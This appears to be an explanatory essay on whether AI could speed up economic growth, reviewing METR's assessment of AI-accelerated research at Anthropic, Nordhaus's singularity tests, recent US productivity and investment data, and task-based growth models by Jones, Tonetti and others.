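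The supply of training data could also become a limit. Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training text in roughly equal proportion, and training compute grows with the product of the two. A 3,000-fold rise in compute would therefore require about 55 times as much text, and people don't write new text nearly that fast. Developers already supplement human writing with model-generated text and with practice on tasks that a program can score. Both are easiest to produce in coding and mathematics, so a shortage of human writing would probably slow progress in other subjects first.

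### AI research with the help of AI

Progress could continue despite these limits if AI made research more productive. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

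Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

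METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the speed-up is 1.9-fold and 80 percent of it comes from AI, AI alone raises the pace by about 70 percent. Readers can't check METR's attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

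Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The range around the estimate of 1.9 is too wide to show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

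OpenAI also reports faster work, but is more cautious about overall progress. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's models could act as a "research intern", doing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much, because many other things could hold it back. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

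In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's top executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

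Both accounts could be true. If each further improvement takes more research, as it did for transistors, AI could contribute a great deal while the index rises no faster than before. The October report still deserves more weight on whether progress has sped up, since it relies on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was giving his opinion. Google's steady index also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry, and suggests that the doubling at Anthropic may be partly specific to that company.

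Even a real doubling in speed might not last, because researchers need computing to test their ideas and could end up waiting for chips as they work faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the view that computing already limits research severely. He thinks the shortage could still appear later, when AI does more of the researchers' work but the number of experiments still depends on the supply of chips.

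## 2015 to 2026: tests of whether computing is about to speed up the economy

Faster progress inside AI companies would matter to most people only if the rest of the economy sped up too. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out which economic statistics should change if that were about to happen. He defines a singularity as a point after which growth keeps rising without limit, and dates it by looking for growth above 20 percent a year. The figures below come from his 2017 revision, which uses data up to 2014 or 2015, and a journal published the final article in 2021.

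### Why only substitution in production has no ceiling

People need food as well as electronic output, and firms need labour, energy and materials as well as information. Cheap computing can therefore raise total growth only if information replaces other goods in what people buy or other inputs in production.

Suppose an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and information keeps getting cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, people spend a growing share of their money on information, and total growth rises towards the growth rate of information. It can't exceed that rate, because total growth is an average of the two rates. In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, and productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. If information starts at 2 percent of spending, its share reaches 2.6 percent after ten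 years, which raises annual growth by only 0.06 percentage points.

Substitution in production has no such ceiling, because firms can use computers to make more computers. In Nordhaus's model:

Y = F(A × K, L)

Y is output, K is the stock of computers and software (he calls it information capital), A is the quality of that capital, and L is labour. If the elasticity between A × K and L is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent as machines improve. Output then becomes proportional to A × K, and:

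growth of output = h + s × Y/K − d

Here h is the growth rate of A, s is the fraction of output that people invest, and d is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. Because output per machine (Y/K) rises with A, the stock of machines grows faster and faster.

Suppose $100 of machines produce $30 of output a year, people invest a fifth of it, and nothing wears out. The stock of machines then grows by 6 percent a year. If their quality also improves by 10 percent a year, output grows by 16 percent. About seven years later, each machine produces twice as much, so the stock grows by 12 percent a year and output by 22 percent. After another seven years, the stock grows by 24 percent and output by 34 percent, even though quality still improves by 10 percent a year.

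If the elasticity is exactly one, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is below one, growth per person fades towards zero.

Nordhaus simulated the acceleration with a constant number of workers, technical change of 10 percent a year in capital, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80 percent, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

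The wait is long because an elasticity of 1.25 is only slightly above one, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of A × K. For capital's share to go from 30 to 80 percent, A × K has to grow about 70,000-fold.

### Nordhaus's six tests

| What the model predicts | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Earlier studies, and business inputs and incomes, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: estimates on both sides of one |
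| Rising productivity growth | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising capital share | All income except pay, 1948–2015 | Positive: up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Capital adjusted for quality, 1960–2012 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Rising share of information capital | Value of private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive: intellectual property rose from 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the total |
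| Hidden gains from computing | TFP by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative: no general acceleration outside computing |

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians miss much of what computers contribute. If they underestimate the improvement in an airline's computers, the airline's productivity should appear to jump, because it produces more from what look like the same inputs. Nordhaus found rapid TFP growth in only one industry, the manufacture of computers and electronics, at 7.6 percent a year.

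He concluded that the singularity was not near, even according to the two tests with positive results. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

The first test matters most, but its result depends on an assumption about technology. Nordhaus estimates the elasticity at 1.08 if technology favours neither capital nor labour, but at 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. He also compared the price of each type of information capital with its share of all capital. For computers, the implied elasticity fell from 1.33 in 1965–1989 to 0.60 in 2000–2015, the opposite of what an approaching singularity would require.

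Consumer spending also showed little sign that computing was about to speed up growth. Across up to 90 categories of goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods as a group gained share, but three of their six categories lost it.

### Objections to the tests

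The six results are less independent than they look. A reply quoted in *Are we approaching the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups them into two kinds of evidence. The respondent accepted both as evidence against an early singularity, but noted that a singularity even a century away would be among the most important facts about the future.

The fourth test may also look for a change in the wrong direction. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates some of the tests every month, leaves it out because each unit of capital would probably produce more and more output once machines did the work. Capital would then fall relative to output. Nordhaus's equations support this objection. Once labour stops mattering, output stays proportional to A × K, so K grows more slowly than output as A rises.

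A more serious difficulty is that clear signs may come late. In Nordhaus's simulation, the mechanism operates for decades before growth becomes extraordinary, and his straight-line projections ignore the acceleration that his model predicts. AI use is also still spreading. In June 2026, 38 percent of US firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the previous two weeks, up from 30 percent in December, according to the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). Among the smallest firms, the figure was 20 percent.

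AI could also change the elasticity itself, as Nordhaus recognized. He wrote that going from two pilots to one doubles productivity per pilot, while going from one to none raises it infinitely. Data from the years when planes had one or two pilots can't be used to estimate how the economy would behave when they have none. The tests are therefore better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at ruling out a later one.

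### The productivity test in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. For each one, it estimates how much the figure would normally vary around its 2010 level, then checks how unusual the latest values are. In July 2026 it rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral ones included growth in output, output per hour and TFP.

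The two tests rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both ratings are partly a result of the method. The lab holds the baseline at its 2010 level, so a series that merely continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this deliberately because the theory predicts a persistent trend, but a strong rating therefore doesn't show that the pace has changed.

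Growth in output per hour has since looked somewhat stronger. In US businesses outside farming, output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to revised Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from December. At the faster rate, it doubles in 30 years instead of 47. But growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so it has only returned to normal. Estimates for single quarters are unreliable, as the bureau first put annualised growth in the third quarter at 3.6 percent and then raised it to 4.9.

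TFP gives less evidence of a speed-up than output per hour does. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between periods of fast and slow productivity growth. It puts the probability of being in a fast period at 57 percent based on output per hour through the end of 2025, but at 21 percent based on TFP. Workers seem to be producing more mainly because they have more equipment. Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that TFP rose by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms worked their staff and machines.

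Weak TFP doesn't rule out a boom in its early stages. When the San Francisco Fed gave its model only the data up to 1997, it got similarly mixed results, although productivity growth was already reviving. Weak TFP also doesn't refute Nordhaus's mechanism, in which all the progress is in machines and so counts largely as capital rather than TFP.

Several other explanations for the rise in output per hour have nothing to do with AI:

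- **Fewer low-paid workers.** Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, which raises the average. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds that a sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.
- **Uncounted workers.** If unauthorised immigrants go on working but drop out of the official data, output per recorded hour looks too high. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns of a bias of this kind.
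- **Busier machines.** The economist Ernie Tedeschi attributes the extra output to heavier use of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

Industry data could help separate these explanations from AI, but so far they are inconclusive. Syverson (2026) found that productivity growth increased more in sectors that used more AI, though the difference could be due to chance. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) also found a link, but it explained little of the overall change. The gains were also concentrated. When the Kansas City Fed (2026) ranked industries from weakest to strongest, the weakest industries, which made up 64 percent of the economy, contributed nothing to the gains on balance.

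Productivity was already growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI before today's language models existed. In early 2019, by the Federal Reserve's measure, productivity growth in information, finance and professional services was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the industries least exposed to AI. In early 2026, the gap was 1.3 points.

### Capital's share, investment and prices

Revised figures put labour's share of income in businesses outside farming at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, slightly below the record low first reported. Capital's share, as Nordhaus measures it, was therefore 47.3 percent. At his pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take about 70 years to reach 80 percent, so the record leaves his timetable almost unchanged.

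The capital share can rise without machines replacing people. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter, and firms can widen their margins without automating anything. Nordhaus's measure also includes depreciation. Computers lose value quickly, so firms that own more of them need more income just to replace them.

The clearest change since 2021 is in investment. The table uses the Federal Reserve's data, with spending at annual rates.

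| Measure | Early 2021 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment in computers | $144 billion | $384 billion (first quarter) | 2.7-fold |
| Construction of data centres | $9 billion | $59 billion (May) | 6.4-fold |
| US production of chips and components (2017 = 100) | 120 | 188 (May) | up 56 percent |
| Korean export price of memory chips (2022 = 100) | 87 | 107 (May) | up 23 percent |
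| Korean export price of all chips (2022 = 100) | 99 | 83 (May) | down 16 percent |

Total GDP in dollars rose by about 40% over those years, so the share spent on computers nearly doubled. Nordhaus's theory predicts that this share will rise as computing gets cheaper, and AI chips did get cheaper relative to their speed. Nvidia's A100 cost $38 per trillion operations per second in 2020, while its B300 cost $17 in 2025. But memory became more expensive, and scarcity can raise spending even when firms aren't substituting computing for other inputs. Firms are also buying to meet demand they expect, which may not appear.

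By July 2026, information-processing equipment had only recovered the share of business equipment that it held in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Households have barely changed their spending. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) notes from bank data that only 2 to 3 percent of households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

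### What building data centres adds to GDP

AI can add to GDP when firms build data centres and again when people use them. To measure the first effect, economists have to subtract imports. If an American company buys a $1 million server made in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and US GDP doesn't change.

Estimates of how much technology investment adds to growth can be much larger when they don't subtract imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the US economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without data centres and information technology, a figure that Lichtenberg (2025) helped to publicise in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that technology investment contributed more than a percentage point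 to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and almost 0.3 points after. They attribute about a fifth of growth over the first nine months of 2025 to technology investment, and about four times as much to consumer spending.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), who compiled the Federal Reserve data, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then allow for trade in computers and parts. Averaging their quarterly figures gives these contributions to annual GDP growth, in percentage points:

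| Period | Investment | Trade in computers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 2023 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| 2025 | 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.52 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so these categories supplied about a third of growth. Knightley's estimate for the year to mid-2026 is similar, at 36 percent after subtracting imports and 44 percent before. But firms were already buying software and office computers before the AI boom, and the same categories contributed 0.34 percentage points to growth in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT came out that November. Compared with 2022, they contributed about 0.2 points more in 2025 and 0.4 more in early 2026.

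US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imported AI equipment cut growth by 1.5 percentage points, but this leaves out what the same equipment added to GDP as investment. Companies had rushed to import some of the equipment before a tariff took effect on 4 December.

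Even the figures that subtract imports could overstate AI's effect if data centres took money and workers from other projects. Business investment outside technology was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from late 2024 to early 2026. According to first estimates in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), homebuilding shrank in the third quarter of 2026 while investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37 percent. The figures could also understate AI's effect, since Knightley estimates very roughly that gains in technology shares have raised consumer spending by the equivalent of 0.4 percent of GDP.

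### What using AI adds

Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs in a data centre costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year, and the computing services sold by new data centres could soon add as much to GDP as building them did.

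That conclusion depends on who rents the rack. Household chatbot subscriptions and exports count directly in GDP. So does the computing an AI company uses to train a model, because statisticians classify it as investment. If a carmaker rents the rack, the rent is a cost of making cars, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more or better cars. Many sales to AI companies depend on investors' willingness to fund more training, so high rents are weak evidence that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

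Estimates of that gain vary widely. Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, according to the Canadian bank BMO. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Anthropic's figures are for potential gains as AI spreads, and the company has an interest in high estimates. Growth in output per hour has risen by 0.8 points since 2019 from all causes, and generative AI was not yet widely used for part of that period.

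## 2017 to 2026: economic models of growth when machines do the work

Computers have mostly made people more productive, and growth still depends on the number of people because production and research require them. Higher incomes stopped leading to larger families in the late nineteenth century, so a richer economy has had no way to produce more workers or researchers. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, a richer economy could build more machines to do that work.

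### Building workers instead of raising them

Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $100,000 and produces $40,000 of output a year, and one robot in 20 wears out each year. Robots do all the work, and people invest a fifth of output in new ones. Each robot then pays for $8,000 of new robots a year, or 8 percent of its own price. After subtracting the 5 percent that wear out, the number of robots grows by 3 percent a year, and so does output:

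growth = share of output invested × (yearly output of a robot / price of a robot) − share that wears out

If the same robot cost $20,000, the economy would grow by 35 percent a year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can replace workers and are also cheap compared with what they produce. Making them cheaper takes ideas.

If machines also do the research, extra output funds more machine researchers, which find ways to make better and cheaper machines. This would restore the feedback loop that sped up growth for thousands of years, with machines in place of people.

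*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) described AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. In its model, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over tasks from people. Growth can explode if machines take over the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that stay with people can hold back the whole economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021, for Open Philanthropy) and the review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) put more weight on the possibility of an explosion. Erdil has also argued that automating any substantial fraction of tasks would greatly raise growth, even if people kept the rest.

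### When AI does the research on AI

The feedback might start in one field. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek ask in the title of a recent paper whether automating AI research is enough for a growth explosion. Ord sets out the central equations. They start from the idea production function, in which L researchers improve a technology A:

A' = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI programs, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing, and let C be the computing available for research. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is C × A. Putting that in place of L gives:

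A' = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next one, even with no additional computers.

The outcome depends heavily on β, which Bloom and colleagues estimated by assuming that λ is one. If β is 0.2, as they found for computer chips, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast each time efficiency doubles. If β is 3.1, their published figure for the whole economy, each doubling slows progress to a little under a quarter of its former pace. AI research may be more like chip research than like the whole economy, but neither figure was estimated for AI programs.

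Ord points out that the equations describe researchers who grow in number but never become smarter. Real AI systems could do both, so the model may be too cautious. But it is also too optimistic, because developers need time to train and test each new system before it can help build the next. If that takes six months, even a tenfold improvement each time gives a hundredfold gain in a year. When λ exceeds β, the equations imply infinite progress by a fixed date, which would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero.

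Better AI programs would raise national output only to the extent that AI can do the work that produces it. The most detailed model so far deals with how much of that work AI can do.

### A model of tasks

Jones and Tonetti describe production with two equations:

total output = [Σ (output of task i)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

output of task i = m × machines + p × people

In the first equation, σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the second, m is how much of the task one machine can do and p is how much one person can do, and both vary by task and over time. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so a carmaker with unlimited painting still needs someone to install the windshields.

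Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms handing tasks to machines when labour becomes expensive, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

In the model, automating a task brings no gain at the moment it happens. Suppose a task costs $30 an hour by hand, and the cost of doing it by machine falls by 10 percent a year. The firm switches when the machine also costs $30, saving nothing at first. A year after the switch it saves $3 an hour, and after seven years it saves more than half the original cost. The gain comes from moving the task to machines, which improve faster than people do.

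### Estimating past automation with ChatGPT

To apply the model to history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over by each date, which no statistical office records. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but instead used Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could in principle do. It then estimated how automated each task was at various dates, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

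In American private business, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti combined these rates with official data on productivity and income. They assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks that need the most labour. This fits an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, that what people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and the reverse. The growth of total factor productivity (TFP) then splits into two parts:

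TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines, has been about −0.1 percent a year in private business since 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. With a capital share of 35 percent, that difference accounts for all of the TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower.

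These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1, and machines would explain almost nothing. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link". The March version's instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture. This slip may not matter much, but nobody has yet checked the estimates against an independent count.

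### What infinite productivity is worth

The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all income, and nothing else changes. Write total output as two groups of tasks, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ:

Y^ρ = (contribution of the automated tasks) + (contribution of the rest)

When firms pay each task what it adds to output, the automated tasks' contribution is a fraction s of the total, and the rest contribute 1 − s. If σ is below one, ρ is negative. An infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks' term vanishes. What remains is:

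(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

Taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. At σ = 0.3 the exponent is 0.43, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9 percent. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for roughly a third of output. Infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by 19 percent. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level.

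| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The elasticity matters little when machines take over a small part of the economy but enormously when they take over most of it. Estimates of its value are still changing. Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, automating half of all inputs produces a 19 percent gain, which fits an elasticity of 0.2.

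The formula understates the gain because it leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged, as if the cognitive workers whom machines replaced then did nothing. Suppose a third of income goes to cognitive workers, a third to other workers and a third to capital. If the cognitive workers all moved to the other jobs and did them equally well, twice as many people would be doing the work that machines can't. At σ = 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

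The difference is larger still when machines take over nearly everything. In an economy where people do every task, machines might become infinitely productive at 95 percent of them. Output would then rise 3.6-fold if the displaced people did nothing, and 72-fold if they all moved to the remaining 5 percent. This partly reconciles Erdil's claim with weak links. Partial automation has a limited effect on the level of output, but the limit may be high, and reaching it quickly would mean fast growth for a time. A 3.6-fold rise is growth of 14 percent a year if spread over ten years, and 2.6 percent a year if spread over 50.

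### Two simulations

The formula describes a single jump. To follow growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add research, which receives a fixed share of output. New ideas improve both people and machines, but they improve machines far more. As machines get better, they take over more tasks in both research and production. Automation therefore raises output, which funds more research, which leads to more automation.

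They simulate two versions of the future. In one, machines keep improving faster than people by 3.6 points a year, the average for private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Jones calls the faster version "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026.

| | Past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
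|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person, March version | about 2.5 percent by 2075 | 6.1 percent in 2030, 9.6 percent in 2040 |
| Growth of income per person, May version | slightly higher | 7.3 percent in 2030, 13 percent in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2 percent growth, March version | 13 percent higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the faster version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. An explosion that takes about 40 years is slow by the standards of this literature, because each weak link limits output until machines can do that task too.

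The dates in the faster version already don't match what has happened. It shows growth of more than 4 percent a year from 2020, but American output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019. If the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry at the end of 2026, it would reach the 13 percent around 2046. The simulation is more useful for estimating how long the process takes once it begins than for forecasting a particular year.

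### The line between steady and explosive growth

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. Suppose the economy becomes 1 percent larger. Research spending also rises by 1 percent, and because ideas are getting harder to find, this eventually yields only about a third of a percent more ideas. Those ideas improve machines and people and let machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti write Φ (capital phi) for the resulting percentage rise in income per person:

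Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × θ)

The 0.5 is the improvement in people from 1 percent more ideas, and θ (theta) is the corresponding improvement in machines. The 0.57 is the ratio of capital's income to labour's in the long run of the model. Φ is 0.95 if θ is 4.13, which matches private business, and 2.06 if θ is 9.96, which matches the computer industry.

When Φ is 0.95, an initial gain of 1 percent leads to a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90, and so on. The gains shrink and add up to 20 percent. When Φ is above one, each gain is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. The long-run growth rate of income per person, for a population growing at rate n, is:

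growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

Even in the "past patterns" future, growth does not stay at 2 percent a year. With population growth of 1 percent a year and a Φ of 0.95, it rises toward 19 percent, but getting there would take centuries, so growth is still below 3 percent in the 2070s.

Kremer's accelerating equation gives a rough date for when growth becomes infinite in the computer-industry version. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and the feedback exceeds one by 1.06, so the wait is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly twice as long because capital has to accumulate as well as ideas.

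A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one to support a claim that growth will not explode. Jones and Tonetti give a second formula that connects Φ to measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ [improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output

With Jones and Tonetti's figures of 0.5, 1.7 and 3 percent, and σ at 0.3, Φ is about one. Raising σ to 0.5 gives 1.3, which implies explosive growth, and lowering it to 0.2 gives 0.9. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, Φ is 0.6. The January calibration, based on the same history, implied explosive growth, so revisions have already moved the result across the threshold. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. In January, Jones and Tonetti projected that income in 2060 would be 19 percent above its old trend, and in March they projected 13 percent.

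Long-run growth depends on whether people must always do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that machines might not do for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night. If 3 percent of tasks stay with people permanently, growth rises for a long time, then falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If automation follows past patterns, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether these weak links are permanent or temporary, so nobody could tell in advance which path the economy was on.

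### Estimates for the next few years

Other economists have asked more narrowly how much AI will add to growth within a decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices that same year and arrived at 0.7 points.

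Acemoglu's approach rests on a rule known as Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving raises national productivity in proportion to spending on the thing that got cheaper. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a version for labour:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work in which firms use it × saving each time

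In their middle scenario for 2030, these are 0.6, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45. (The last is a logarithm, equivalent to a cost reduction of about 36 percent.) Multiplied together, they give a total TFP gain of 3.2 percent. Because the uncertain numbers are multiplied, halving each of the last three cuts the gain to an eighth. Two estimates can therefore differ sevenfold, as Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's do, without differing very much on any one number.

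The formula assumes that AI does a limited set of tasks somewhat more cheaply. It includes no feedback from output to research or from research to automation, so a low estimate is only weak evidence against explosive growth in later decades.

Korinek and colleagues, in a paper from a research institute at Anthropic, show that growth can become very fast without an explosion. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the middle one, and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent a year because AI goes from doing very little to doing almost half of today's cognitive work within a few years. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

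Jones helped to write both papers, but their assumptions differ, so the scenarios show a 32 percent gain from automating half of cognitive work while the other paper shows 19 percent from automating all of it. The scenarios use an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3. They also let displaced workers take other jobs and let investors supply more machines when returns rise, both of which the 19 percent estimate leaves out.

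Faster research adds almost nothing in these scenarios. On the extreme path, research spending rises with GDP, and the stock of ideas would eventually grow 10 percent but grows only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Is AI different from earlier machines?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have written the same equations ten years ago. He thinks the model measures automation's contribution to past growth well but gives people who expect AI to be different no reason to change their minds.

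The split may be narrower than his title suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Only a minority expected explosive growth, even among employees of AI companies. The median respondent in every group expected annual US GDP growth of 2.5 percent, about half a percentage point above official medium-run forecasts.

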